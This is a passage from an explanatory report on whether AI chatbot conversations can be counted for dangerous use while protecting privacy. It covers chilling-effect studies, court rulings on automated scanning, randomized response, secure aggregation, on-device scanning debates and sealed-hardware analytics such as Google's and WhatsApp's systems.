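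The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such as terrorism. Common Dreams (2016), relaying Reuters, reports that views rose from a low of about 2.2 million a month to 3.0 million in the 16 months before the June 2013 disclosures. Views fell 27% to 2.2 million within two months, later dipped below 2.0 million, and were steady at under 2.5 million 14 months after the disclosures. The timing fits a chilling effect. But the final level was within the range from before the disclosures, so the case for a lasting effect depends on assuming that the earlier rise would have continued. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably contributed to the peak, because news also sends people to these articles.

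Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's search statistics for 282 terms in eleven countries. According to Tucker, in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, some of the terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, says that raters judged how sensitive each term was, and that after June 2013 people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the fall at 5%. Marthews, who runs a campaign group, thought there might be an effect, but Tucker had expected none, which makes the result a little more convincing. Comparing many terms and countries also makes it less vulnerable to a single news event.

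An experiment by Festic, Buchi and colleagues tested the effect more directly. They followed a representative sample over time and found that exposure to dataveillance (the automated monitoring of people through their data) made individuals less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things online. However, people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less. Someone can also feel uneasy and still ask the question. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect From Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes an earlier study in which some participants posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew someone was monitoring their social media.

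Studies of chatbot users have found worry more clearly than silence:

- In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants feared that the government could get at conversations about subjects such as abortion, and one thought certain prompts might be "red flags". But most were comfortable with what the chatbot inferred about them.
- In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they disclosed more when the chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few avoided voice conversations because they thought they would reveal too much.
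- In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants became more cautious after using a panel that drew attention to private details in their prompts. One said she had started removing or faking them.

Many users may write freely because they don't know what happens to their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such findings. A telemetry law would be in the news, so users' current behaviour is a poor guide to how they would react to it.

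None of these studies separates the effect of a program from that of the people behind it. The Wikipedia readers and Google users had learned that a government was collecting data that its officers could read. To test whether a counter alone deters people, a researcher would have to tell some chatbot users that a program counts and deletes chats, tell others that staff may read flagged chats, tell a third group nothing, and compare what they ask. Providers already scan chats, so the relevant effect is any further deterrence from a government report. Self-censorship would also distort the statistics. If a publicised count led both novelists and poisoners to use a model on their own computers, the count would fall even if the danger had not fallen.

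### A counter, a suspension and a human reader

Suppose a classifier labels an interaction, adds one to a total and discards both the text and the label. Posner would see no invasion, and neither would Macnish if the program counts as a machine that can't understand what it reads. Someone who thinks privacy means control over one's information could still object to the new use of the text. The remaining harm would come from users' fears and from the chance that the provider later changes the program. Both seem small if the design works as described, but users can't check that it does. Some real systems keep much more. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that one assistant's provider may keep the classifier's scores for seven years, five years longer than the flagged conversations.

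A classifier could also suspend a user's account without anyone reading the conversations. Posner's argument doesn't address that harm, because it concerns only privacy. Elliott and Soifer distinguish our interest in how other people see us from what they call security interests, meaning protection against harm that others do with our information. Their examples include a bank that refuses a loan because of an automated credit rating, and a social media company that suspends an account with no explanation beyond a breach of its terms. In the earlier example, a provider that suspended an account for each flag could suspend as many as 10,000 harmless users to stop 90 dangerous ones. Human review could prevent most of those mistakes, but employees would have to read harmless people's conversations, which would reduce those people's privacy.

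If staff read the flagged text, the claim that no one looks no longer applies. Posner himself acknowledged in The New Republic's *Wire Trap* that FISA would be an obstacle for an officer who wanted to examine a conversation the computer had picked out. For Macnish, the people whose conversations staff read have lost privacy, and in the example more than 99% of them did nothing dangerous. Hiding their names helps somewhat. Elliott and Soifer imagine a woman caught in public with only a small towel, who might protect her privacy best by wrapping it around her head. But the text of a chat can identify its author, as the Sherlock Holmes prompt did, even when the name is hidden. In the Florida sheriff's case, Anthropic's staff opened what the user regarded as her diary because a program had flagged it.

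### Automated scanning in court

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into stages that roughly match these three cases. It said that intercepting messages in bulk and immediately discarding part of them is not a particularly significant interference with private life. The interference grows as the process continues, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the content. Unlike Posner, the court didn't treat the machine stage as harmless, but it gave that stage much less weight than human examination.

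In 2013, a US federal judge refused to dismiss Wiretap Act claims against Google over its scanning of Gmail messages for advertising purposes, even though a program did the scanning. Google had argued that the scanning was an ordinary part of its business.

Criminal courts have mostly considered this question in cases about child sexual abuse images. An email company computes a hash, a short identifying code, for each attachment and compares it with the hashes of known images. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so the company needs no warrant. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the government may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as it doesn't go further.

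In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that the analyst's review was a search, because the center was a government entity or agent and the analyst had gone further than AOL. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts found that the government had acted in good faith.

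*Ackerman* left open whether an official needs a warrant to open only the file that the program matched. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), one appeals court held that no warrant was needed, because a hash match made the file's contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court disagreed because no Google employee had looked at Wilson's attachments, so the officer who opened them learned more than Google had. If fewer than one in 100 of a language model's flags is correct, nobody can be virtually certain what a flagged conversation contains, so even the reasoning in *Miller* would not let police read it without a warrant.

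A compulsory telemetry law raises a further problem, because a private company's search can count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required or encouraged the tests. Courts have generally declined to treat email scanning this way, partly because federal law requires companies to report the abuse images they find but not to look for them. A compulsory telemetry law would require every provider to search, by classifying every interaction.

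The government's weaker reply would be to compare a classifier that outputs one label to a drug dog. The Supreme Court has held that a dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, because it reveals only contraband. The label would reveal lawful conversations as well, since a question about anthrax is usually legal. The better reply is that the court upheld the railway tests as reasonable without warrants because they served public safety and not ordinary law enforcement. A telemetry law could rely on the same reasoning if its counts went to a safety agency and the police couldn't use them to find suspects.

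## Can the user's own device do the classifying?

A provider can count a conversation without examining it if the user's own phone or computer classifies it. The provider would send a classifier to the device, as part of an app or an update, to label each interaction there. The device would send the server only the label, f(x) in the earlier notation, and keep the text, x.

If a user's phone sent the bare label "biological weapons", the server would receive the most damaging information about the conversation and none of the context that might explain it. Designers therefore disguise the label before it leaves the phone, either by adding random errors or by encrypting it so that the server can read only a total.

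Classifying on the device has two advantages over classifying on a server. The device already holds the user's history, so a program could compare Monday's question with Friday's without the provider keeping either. The device can also limit how much its owner adds to a count, for example to one per month, so no server needs a running tally for each account.

The classifier has to fit on the user's device. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a language model that rates the psychological safety of AI conversations entirely on the rater's own computer. Raters usually strip out names and send the rest to a hosted model, but they may miss identifying details. The local model sends nothing, but its file is about 27 gigabytes, and it needs a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory or a Linux computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and spare ordinary memory. A phone would need a much smaller classifier, which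 would probably make more mistakes.

### Randomized response

Social scientists have used randomized response for decades to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each person gives the true answer with a known probability and otherwise gives the opposite one. No single answer proves what that person did, but the interviewer can use the known probability to correct the total.

Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, analyse the software version. It satisfies local differential privacy, which means that the guarantee covers each message as it leaves the device. The guarantee holds even if the server is malicious and every other user is helping it. For a yes-or-no question, the device sends the true answer with probability

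p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. At ε = 1, it tells the truth about 73% of the time.

Suppose 10 million people use a service and 100 of them asked for something dangerous this month. The harmless users' phones will send about 2.69 million false "yes" answers. The 100 dangerous users raise the expected number of "yes" answers by only 46, while the actual total typically varies by about 1,400 by chance.

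If Y phones out of n answer "yes", the server estimates the true number as

C = (Y − nq) / (p − q).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, except that the designer chose the error rates and therefore knows them exactly. Each answer has a variance of pq, and dividing by p − q magnifies the error. The variance of the estimate is then n × pq / (p − q)², which simplifies to n × e^ε / (e^ε − 1)². Its square root is the typical error:

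√n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

With 10 million users and ε = 1, the standard deviation of the estimated count is 3,162 × 0.96, or about 3,000. If there were 100 true cases, the published estimate could easily be 2,500 or −2,000.

A trusted curator would be far more accurate because it would add noise only once, to the total, for a typical error of about 1.4. With randomized response, each of the 10 million phones adds its own noise. The table gives typical errors for these users at several privacy settings.

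| ε | Chance that a phone answers truthfully | Error with randomized response | Error with a trusted curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 6,260 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 73% | 3,030 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 1,350 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 98% | 440 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 58 | 0.2 |

With the error of 58 in the last row, the provider could at least tell whether there were 100 cases or 1,000. But at ε = 8, about 3,350 harmless users' phones would answer "yes" by chance, alongside those of the 100 dangerous users. Anyone who obtained a list of the phones that answered "yes", such as the police, could conclude that about one in 35 belonged to a dangerous user, when the rate among all users was one in 100,000.

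Adding users helps, because the count grows in proportion to the number of users, n, while the error grows only with √n, but it doesn't help enough for rare events. If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, then at ε = 1 the error is at least as large as the count until the service has about 9.2 billion users, which is more than the world's population.

Randomized response is more useful for common behaviour. With ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users and ε = 1, its error would be about 25,000, while OpenAI estimates that roughly one million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company with a good enough classifier could therefore estimate suicidal intent this way, but not requests for help with a biological weapon, which are too rare.

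Google built a randomized response system called RAPPOR into its Chrome browser. Google used it to learn, for example, which home pages users had set, because an unexpected home page can be a sign of malicious software. Chrome answered some questions every 30 minutes. If it had added new random errors each time, Google could have averaged the answers and recovered the true value. RAPPOR therefore draws one noisy answer for each true value, stores it and bases all later reports on it. Wang and colleagues calculate that the protection in Chrome corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 or 7.8, depending on the setting, which is a loose guarantee even for something as ordinary as a home page.

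Asking about several categories at once increases the error. With the four categories of the invented March report, the formula from Wang and colleagues gives an error of about 4,000 for a rare category at ε = 1. Their better methods for questions with many possible answers still have twice the error of the yes-or-no case.

### Secure aggregation

Randomized response is inaccurate because each phone has to add enough noise to hide its own answer. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of many phones' numbers but nothing about any individual number, so noise needs to be added only once.

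In a simplified example, three phones hold the labels 0, 1 and 0. Each phone adds a secret random number (58, 23 and 91, respectively) to its label and sends the result. The server receives 58, 24 and 91. It can't determine whether 24 is a label of 0 plus a secret of 24 or a label of 1 plus a secret of 23. The numbers it received add up to 173. If it then receives only the total of the secrets, 172, it can subtract and find that one phone reported a 1. Real protocols draw the secrets from a vast range.

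The hard part is letting the server learn the total of the secrets without learning any individual one. Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited their use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a replacement in which each phone sends one message and can then disconnect. Small committees of other users' phones hold hints that together unlock the total, which already includes differential-privacy noise. Google runs the server's part inside sealed hardware as a second layer of protection, and the individual values remain encrypted even there.

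With 10 million users and ε = 1, this can bring the error down from about 3,000 to somewhere near the curator's 1.4, although no single party sees anyone's label. That makes secure aggregation the best available answer to the counting problem, but users still have to trust several things:

- **The committee.** If enough members cooperated with the server, they could unlock individual labels. A company able to invent thousands of fake phones might try to fill the committees with them.
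- **The other contributors.** A server could combine one real phone with 999 fake ones that all report 0, and the sum would then be the real phone's label. Differential-privacy noise blurs that result, so the noise is needed even when the cryptography works perfectly.
- **The software on the phone.** The mathematics hides the label in transit. It doesn't show that the app assigned the label honestly, or that the app isn't also sending the text by another route.

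The server also has to trust the phones. It can't see individual values, so it can't detect a phone that reports 1,000 instead of 1 unless the protocol makes each phone prove that its number is in the allowed range. Such a proof wouldn't detect a phone that always reports 0, because 0 is in the allowed range.

An exact sum also doesn't correct a bad classifier's errors. If the classifier in the earlier worked example ran on phones, secure aggregation would report its total of 10,090 flags almost perfectly, but nobody could read a sample of the flagged conversations and discover that 10,000 of the flags were wrong. Gascón and Raykova recognise the need to check. Google plans to use the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features, to estimate how often its classifiers are right from metadata about their performance. To make that estimate, Google would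 need some information from the phone about whether a given alert was correct.

### WhatsApp's scam alerts

WhatsApp gets that sign from its users. In August 2026, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, published an early technical overview of Scam Alert, an optional feature that it had begun testing with a limited group. Turning it on downloads a small machine-learning model that examines incoming messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported. If a message looks like a scam, a warning appears in the chat, and the sender can't see it. The user can block the sender, report the chat or carry on talking. Users who mark the chat as trusted stop seeing warnings in it, and can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages they received, to improve the model.

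Meta counts how many warnings the feature shows and which action people take afterwards. The counting works as follows:

1. The phone adds up its own warnings and actions over a period such as a day. It keeps the underlying records and later deletes them.
2. At a random time when the phone is idle, the app fetches a list of counting jobs. It rejects any job whose ε, δ or minimum group size falls short of limits built into the app.
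3. The app checks that the machines that will receive the data are running the published program. If the check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the counts and sends them through an outside company's relay, which removes its internet address. An anonymous credential proves that the message comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing which one.
5. Sealed hardware merges the counts from many phones, drops results from groups that are too small, adds noise and passes only the totals to WhatsApp.

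Unlike Google's design, Meta's has the sealed hardware decrypt each phone's counts before merging them, so the secrecy of a single phone's counts depends on that hardware. Meta acknowledges that such hardware isn't perfectly secure and relies partly on the relay, which prevents anyone from directing a chosen user's data to a chosen machine.

Meta says that not even the fact that the app detected a scam reaches its servers unless the user reports it. But the phone does send out the warning counts, encrypted, to a machine Meta says it can't look into. Both statements can be true only if sending the counts to that machine doesn't qualify as sending them to Meta's servers.

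The counts still give Meta some evidence of the classifier's accuracy. If users saw 1,000 warnings and marked 400 of the chats as trusted, Meta could guess that about 40% of the warnings were wrong, though some victims will trust a scammer. This estimate is possible because the classifier is meant to protect the user, who therefore has a reason to leave it on and correct its mistakes. In a count of dangerous AI use, the user is the person under suspicion, so a correction is weaker evidence that the flag was wrong, because a poisoner would mark it as mistaken just as an innocent novelist might.

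Scam Alert also has protections against misuse of the classifier. Meta can't give one person a special model, because WhatsApp installs a model only after checking it against a public log run by another company, and requests to download it are anonymous. Meta also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outside researchers can test whether it detects anything other than scams. But scammers can test it too, rewording a message at home until no warning appears. Someone seeking help with a poison could do the same with any classifier that a provider installs on his computer.

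### Apple's plan and the case against scanning phones

Scam Alert reports its findings only to the user. The most heated debate about on-device classifiers is over those that would report to someone else, an approach known as client-side scanning.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would compare a hash of each photo with the hashes of images that child-protection organisations had already identified, as email companies do with attachments. Apple chose a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same when someone resizes or re-encodes the picture. Cryptography would prevent Apple from learning about photos that didn't match, and anyone could avoid the check by turning off iCloud backup for photos.

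Two months later, fourteen computer scientists, including several inventors of modern cryptography, published their objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that Apple had used some of the best talent in the field and still hadn't produced a secure and trustworthy design. Client-side scanning, they argued, examines everything on a device as antivirus software does, but works against the owner instead of for him. They regarded it as bulk interception run on people's own phones, because it examines everybody without a warrant or individual suspicion.

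Their second argument is that once the scanner is on every phone, only a policy decision keeps it from looking for other material. They noted that the European Union had already mentioned terrorism and organised crime, and they expected courts to face demands to block intimate images posted without consent and then copyright infringement. Apple's list of targets came from child-protection organisations, so a government could also pressure those organisations.

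They also argued that moving the scanner to the phone makes it weaker. Criminals can study a program on their own device. Phones are easier to break into than a company's servers, and the scanner gives an intruder, or a controlling partner, another tool. A phone also can't compare messages across millions of accounts, as a server's spam filter does. Abelson and colleagues gave the example of a list of some 5,000 words about drugs and guns that Europol, the EU's police agency, used to search text. The same list on every phone would flag law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

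Apple withdrew its plan, and people still dispute why. An open letter from scientists in 2023 said Apple had acted because of privacy concerns and because others had already manipulated the system. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* called this speculation and noted that Apple still detects sensitive photos on its devices. It also rejected the letter's comparison with spyware, saying that client-side scanning has no technical connection with letting someone into a device. This answers the claim that a scanner by itself gives someone access to a device, but it is a weaker reply to Abelson and colleagues, who worry that an intruder could take over the scanner or corrupt its list of targets.

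Only some of this applies to an anonymous count, because the scanner that Abelson and colleagues criticized could report individuals, while a secure total can't be used to accuse anyone. The danger of expansion remains, because a provider could start collecting names with just a software update. A public log like WhatsApp's would let outsiders notice a new model but wouldn't stop a government from requiring one.

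### The European child-abuse proposal

The European Union has had the same dispute since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which opponents call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the draft would have let an authority order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months and for signs of grooming for up to 12. For encrypted services, the scanning would have to happen on users' phones. The German article *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* recounts that the European Parliament rejected this part of the draft, and that the member states later did too, after years of negotiation.

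Supporters of detection focus on child abuse images and the children in them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) says that "without voluntary detection, effective protection cannot be sustained". According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the Council, which represents the member states, says that scanning helps identify victims, assists investigations and limits the spread of the material. When the EU's temporary legal basis for scanning was about to lapse in April 2026, more than 245 organisations signed a letter of protest, which Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) publicised.

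Their strongest point is that user complaints rarely expose people who trade these images. Encryption also stops the provider from looking for the images on its servers, so the search has to happen on the phone. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), France expressed "serious concern" that the temporary rules leave out encrypted communications. The Parliament wants to limit searches to suspects whom a court has approved, but a spokeswoman for the Internet Watch Foundation told TechRadar that this would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem.

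Opponents reply that the technology isn't good enough. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes an open letter that more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed in December 2026. The scientists wrote that nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent, and that even the matching of known images is less precise and easier to evade than its makers claim. The Internet Watch Foundation's technology chief has called such criticisms misconceptions. If the scientists are right about new material, a classifier might wrongly flag 3% of harmless messages, or 300,000 out of every 10 million.

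In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending the temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily, and the rules expired on 3 April. In July more members again voted against the rules than for them, 311 to 228, but the Council reinstated them that month until April 2028, in a version the Parliament had amended. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026) reports that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. The companies that scan are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo.

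The permanent law was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. A year earlier, both the Parliament and the Council had opposed any duty to scan encrypted services on the device, which the Internet Society welcomed in its *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*. But a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, would remove the voluntary scheme's explicit protection for encryption. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then choose to scan on phones, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The negotiators hoped to finish at a session scheduled for 8 December.

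Neither side's case fully applies to AI. The best argument for scanning phones depends on a list of images that human analysts have already confirmed as illegal. No comparable list of dangerous prompts exists, and most questions about pathogens are legal, so counting weapons requests would need the kind of language classifier whose error rates the scientists criticise. However, supporters of scanning want to find and rescue particular children, which a total can't do, whereas a regulator who wants to know whether dangerous use is rising doesn't need names.

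### Hosted models and local models

The provider of a hosted chatbot has to receive a question in order to answer it, and could run its own classifier on the text at any time. If a classifier on the user's phone labeled the question and added the label to a perfectly secure total, the user would still be protected only as long as the provider chose not to classify the text itself. The provider could promise that without the expense of sending a classifier to millions of phones.

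The design makes sense where the provider doesn't receive readable text. The clearest case is a model that runs on the user's own machine. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) explain that light features in messaging apps can use small models on the phone, while heavier ones have to send text to larger models on servers. They recommend processing on the device whenever possible. When the text of encrypted messages has to go to a server, they want the service to use it only to fulfil that user's request. A server that counted dangerous requests for a regulator would break this condition.

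The other case is a server that processes text its operator can't read, either because sealed hardware hides the text or because it stays encrypted throughout. The operator can't check the text for misuse, so a label computed on the phone might be the only information it gets.

The weakness in both cases is that people control their own devices. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can choose the software that runs it and so avoid any program with a classifier that reports to a regulator. A careless student asking an alarming question would probably leave the classifier running, but a person planning an attack would have good reason to remove it. If 80 of the 100 dangerous users in the example removed it, the regulator would receive a count of about 20 with a typical error of 1.4, and the small error would make the wrong count look trustworthy.

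A provider with a blinded server has more leverage, because it can refuse any request that doesn't come from its own unmodified app. WhatsApp's anonymous credentials already do something similar for its counts. But businesses usually connect their own software to a hosted model and send requests from their own servers, so the "user's device" is a machine that the customer's engineers run and can change. To require an approved classifier there, the provider would have to police the customer's computers, and many of these customers pay for privacy terms to keep the provider out.

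## Can conversations be counted inside sealed hardware or under encryption?

A classifier can run on a provider's servers without its staff being able to see the text. It can run in a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or use cryptography that allows calculations on encrypted data. Google already uses TEEs to produce statistics from people's voice recordings. Researchers have used cryptography to check AI agents' actions and to run small language models, but the cryptography is far too slow for large ones.

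### Trusted execution environments

Whoever administers a server can ordinarily read everything in its memory. Cloud companies divide one machine among several customers with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read each customer's data. A TEE removes that access. The processor generates an encryption key that no software can read and encrypts data with it before sending the data to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. The processor also turns off the debugging tools that programmers use to watch a program as it runs.

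The text still has to be readable inside the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model combines its inputs with its weights in long series of multiplications, which need the actual values. A trusted execution environment (TEE) therefore hides the text from everyone outside it while a program inside works on plaintext.

Hiding the text helps only if the user knows what that program does, because a program in a TEE could still send every prompt to an advertiser. Remote attestation tells the user's device which program is running:

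1. As the sealed area starts up, the processor computes a hash of the software it is loading. This hash is called the measurement, and changing one character of the software changes it.
2. The chip signs a report containing the measurement. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer put into that chip, and the manufacturer issues certificates confirming that the chip is genuine.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the measurement with the one for the published program.
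4. If they match, the phone opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area, and sends the text.

This works when the phone and the program are online together. If the text arrives hours before it is processed, a separate key service can hold the decryption keys and release each one only to a program with an approved measurement. An employee could copy the encrypted files and start a modified program in another TEE, but that program's measurement would be different, so the key service would not release the key.

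WhatsApp's AI features use the direct method. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone checks the server's measurements before sending any messages. The system uses the same kind of anonymous credential and outside relay as Scam Alert.

### One voice note through Google's system

Google developed its system, "provably private insights", because the other ways of collecting statistics from phones had serious drawbacks. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), by Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, a company could either have each phone add excessive noise or ask users to trust it to add the noise honestly on its servers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the server add the noise once, while phones check that the server is running the right program. Google first used the method in its phone keyboard, according to Google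 Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

It now also uses the method in Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of someone who dictates a reminder to call an insurance office. The note includes a client's name, a policy number and a home address. The system would handle it as follows:

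1. The phone decides whether to upload the transcript. Google takes only a subset, from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from Google's key service, which itself runs in a TEE. It checks that the service's software appears in a public log designed so that nobody can secretly alter it.
3. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy parameters ε and δ, and how many times Google may use the upload. The phone checks that this policy is in the public log too, so Google can't give one user a weaker policy than everyone else.
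4. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted file and pass it around. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that match the attached policy.
5. Inside a TEE on an AMD processor, a language model called Gemma 3 4B reads the transcript and assigns it a category, such as "reminder". It is a small open-weight model with about four billion parameters. The program gives it one upload at a time and resets it afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next person's text.
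6. Another sealed program limits how much each upload can add to the totals, sums the categories and adds noise. The key service lets the result out only after recording that the program has used those uploads.

Google's analysts get a chart of topics. They never see the transcript or the label that Gemma gave it.

According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), the key service enforces the limit on reuse by keeping its record of used uploads in the same protected memory as the decryption keys. If Google restarted the service to clear the record, it would also destroy the keys, and the uploads would become unreadable.

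The system also has to protect the settings that determine the noise, such as the limit on how many categories one upload may count towards. Google's software sets this limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload, measured on a random portion of the uploads. Cheu and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this step if the software added no noise to it. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator mixes it with 99 fake uploads, of which 82 have one category and 17 have two. Alice's value is then the 83rd, so the limit comes out as 1 or 2 and reveals which she has. The software therefore adds noise when it chooses the limit, and it uses different uploads for choosing the limit and for counting.

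Deletion is less certain because the key service, which erases each decryption key after its expiry date, has to take the time from Google's clock. If Google set the clock far back, new keys would look expired and phones would stop uploading. If Google set it far forward, the service would erase the keys to earlier uploads. Google therefore has good reason to keep the clock accurate, but users can't verify that it deletes their data on time.

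### Privacy parameters and scale

Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 for each user in the published chart of Recorder topics. However, Cheu and colleagues say that the system currently treats each upload as a separate unit of privacy. To guarantee ε = 1 for each user, Google must therefore schedule uploads carefully, for example one per phone in each reporting period. Otherwise the parameters add up, and someone whose phone uploaded 20 notes would have only ε = 20. Google plans to group each user's uploads inside the TEE, using an identifier that its ordinary servers can't see.

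Tandon says the system handles on the order of 100,000 inputs in a single run. It uses only ordinary processors, and she says speed and memory are significant obstacles to larger workloads and to models with more than 20 billion parameters. Graphics processors would help, but they have their own memory, which also needs sealing. Nvidia's H100 can do this, and Google plans to use both the H100 and its own AI chips.

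### Could it count dangerous use?

Google built the system to find out what people do with its features, but a provider could use the same method to count dangerous conversations by asking the model whether each one seeks help with a biological weapon. The noise would be a minor problem. For 10 million conversations, the provider would need 100 runs of 100,000 each. If each run added its own noise at ε = 1, the combined total would typically be off by about 14. The earlier worked example has 100 dangerous interactions among 10 million, so the provider could detect a doubling if the classifier made no mistakes.

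As with Urania, the system would hide rare categories if it discovered its own, so the provider would have to name them in advance. In Tandon's example, the system releases "reminder" and "business meeting" but withholds an invented category, "alien encounter".

The classifier's mistakes are a much bigger problem than the noise. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 false flags in that example. The earlier remedy was for people to read some of the flagged conversations, but here nobody can, because the text and its label never leave the sealed area. Lagzdin and Ramage propose using a second language model inside the TEE to check Recorder's summaries. A provider could confirm weapons flags the same way, but both models may mistake the same crime novel for a real request.

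An auditor could also submit 1,000 invented requests for help with weapons in a separate run and see how many the system counted. If it counted about 900, its sensitivity on those examples would be about 90%. This test doesn't require access to anyone's text, but like other synthetic tests it can't measure the false-positive rate on real users.

The model processes each upload separately, so the system would also miss dangerous use spread over several sessions unless the phone combined the related conversations into one upload.

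Recorder's statistics cover only people who agreed to share data, so anyone planning an attack can avoid being counted by leaving the setting off. A law could require the upload, but users who control their devices might still block it. As with counting on the device, a sealed counter protects a chatbot's users from the provider only if the model that answers is also sealed.

### Who chooses the question?

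The access policy doesn't include the question that the model answers. The operator supplies the question and the model's weights while the system is running. Cheu and colleagues don't need to fix the question in advance, because the privacy guarantee covers the totals whatever the question is. Tandon sums this up as "Any prompt in DP Histogram out".

This protects individuals well. If Google asked Gemma to answer "yes" only for the transcript that mentioned a particular insurance policy number, the noise would make it hard to tell whether the true count was 0 or 1. A search like the one in the Sherlock Holmes warrant would return a noisy number with no account attached.

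Such a system protects groups much less than individuals. The operator could switch from asking what people talk about to asking whether they criticise the government or plan to join a union. If 4,000 people did, the published total would be accurate to within a few people. The public log wouldn't show the change, because the approved programs and privacy parameters would stay the same. A government that received weapons statistics from the system could ask for political statistics without anyone rewriting the software.

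WhatsApp's arrangement is stricter on this point. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an independent security review of WhatsApp's message-summary feature, the internet company Cloudflare keeps public logs of the approved program images and of hashes of the prompts given to the language model. Comparing hashes shows whether a prompt has changed without revealing its wording. For a telemetry system, the provider could publish the whole question and put its hash in the access policy. This would make the system less flexible, because an upload approved for one question couldn't be used for another. Google presents frequent changes to the prompt as an advantage.

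### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version of RSA, an old encryption method, shows how this works. Someone encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. A server that sees only 8 and 27, and doesn't have the decryption key, can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The key's owner decrypts 18 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 6, the product of 2 and 3.

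This toy version is easy to break, and it can only multiply. Modern schemes can add as well, which is enough for a simple classifier. If a text has been turned into numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

A server can compute this score on encrypted numbers, and whoever holds the key can decrypt it and check whether it is above a threshold. Large language models also need operations other than addition and multiplication, and they repeat them at enormous scale. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption wasn't mature enough to run AI models. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security review for Google, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) estimate that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle,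 such as producing a digital signature.

### Auditing an agent under encryption

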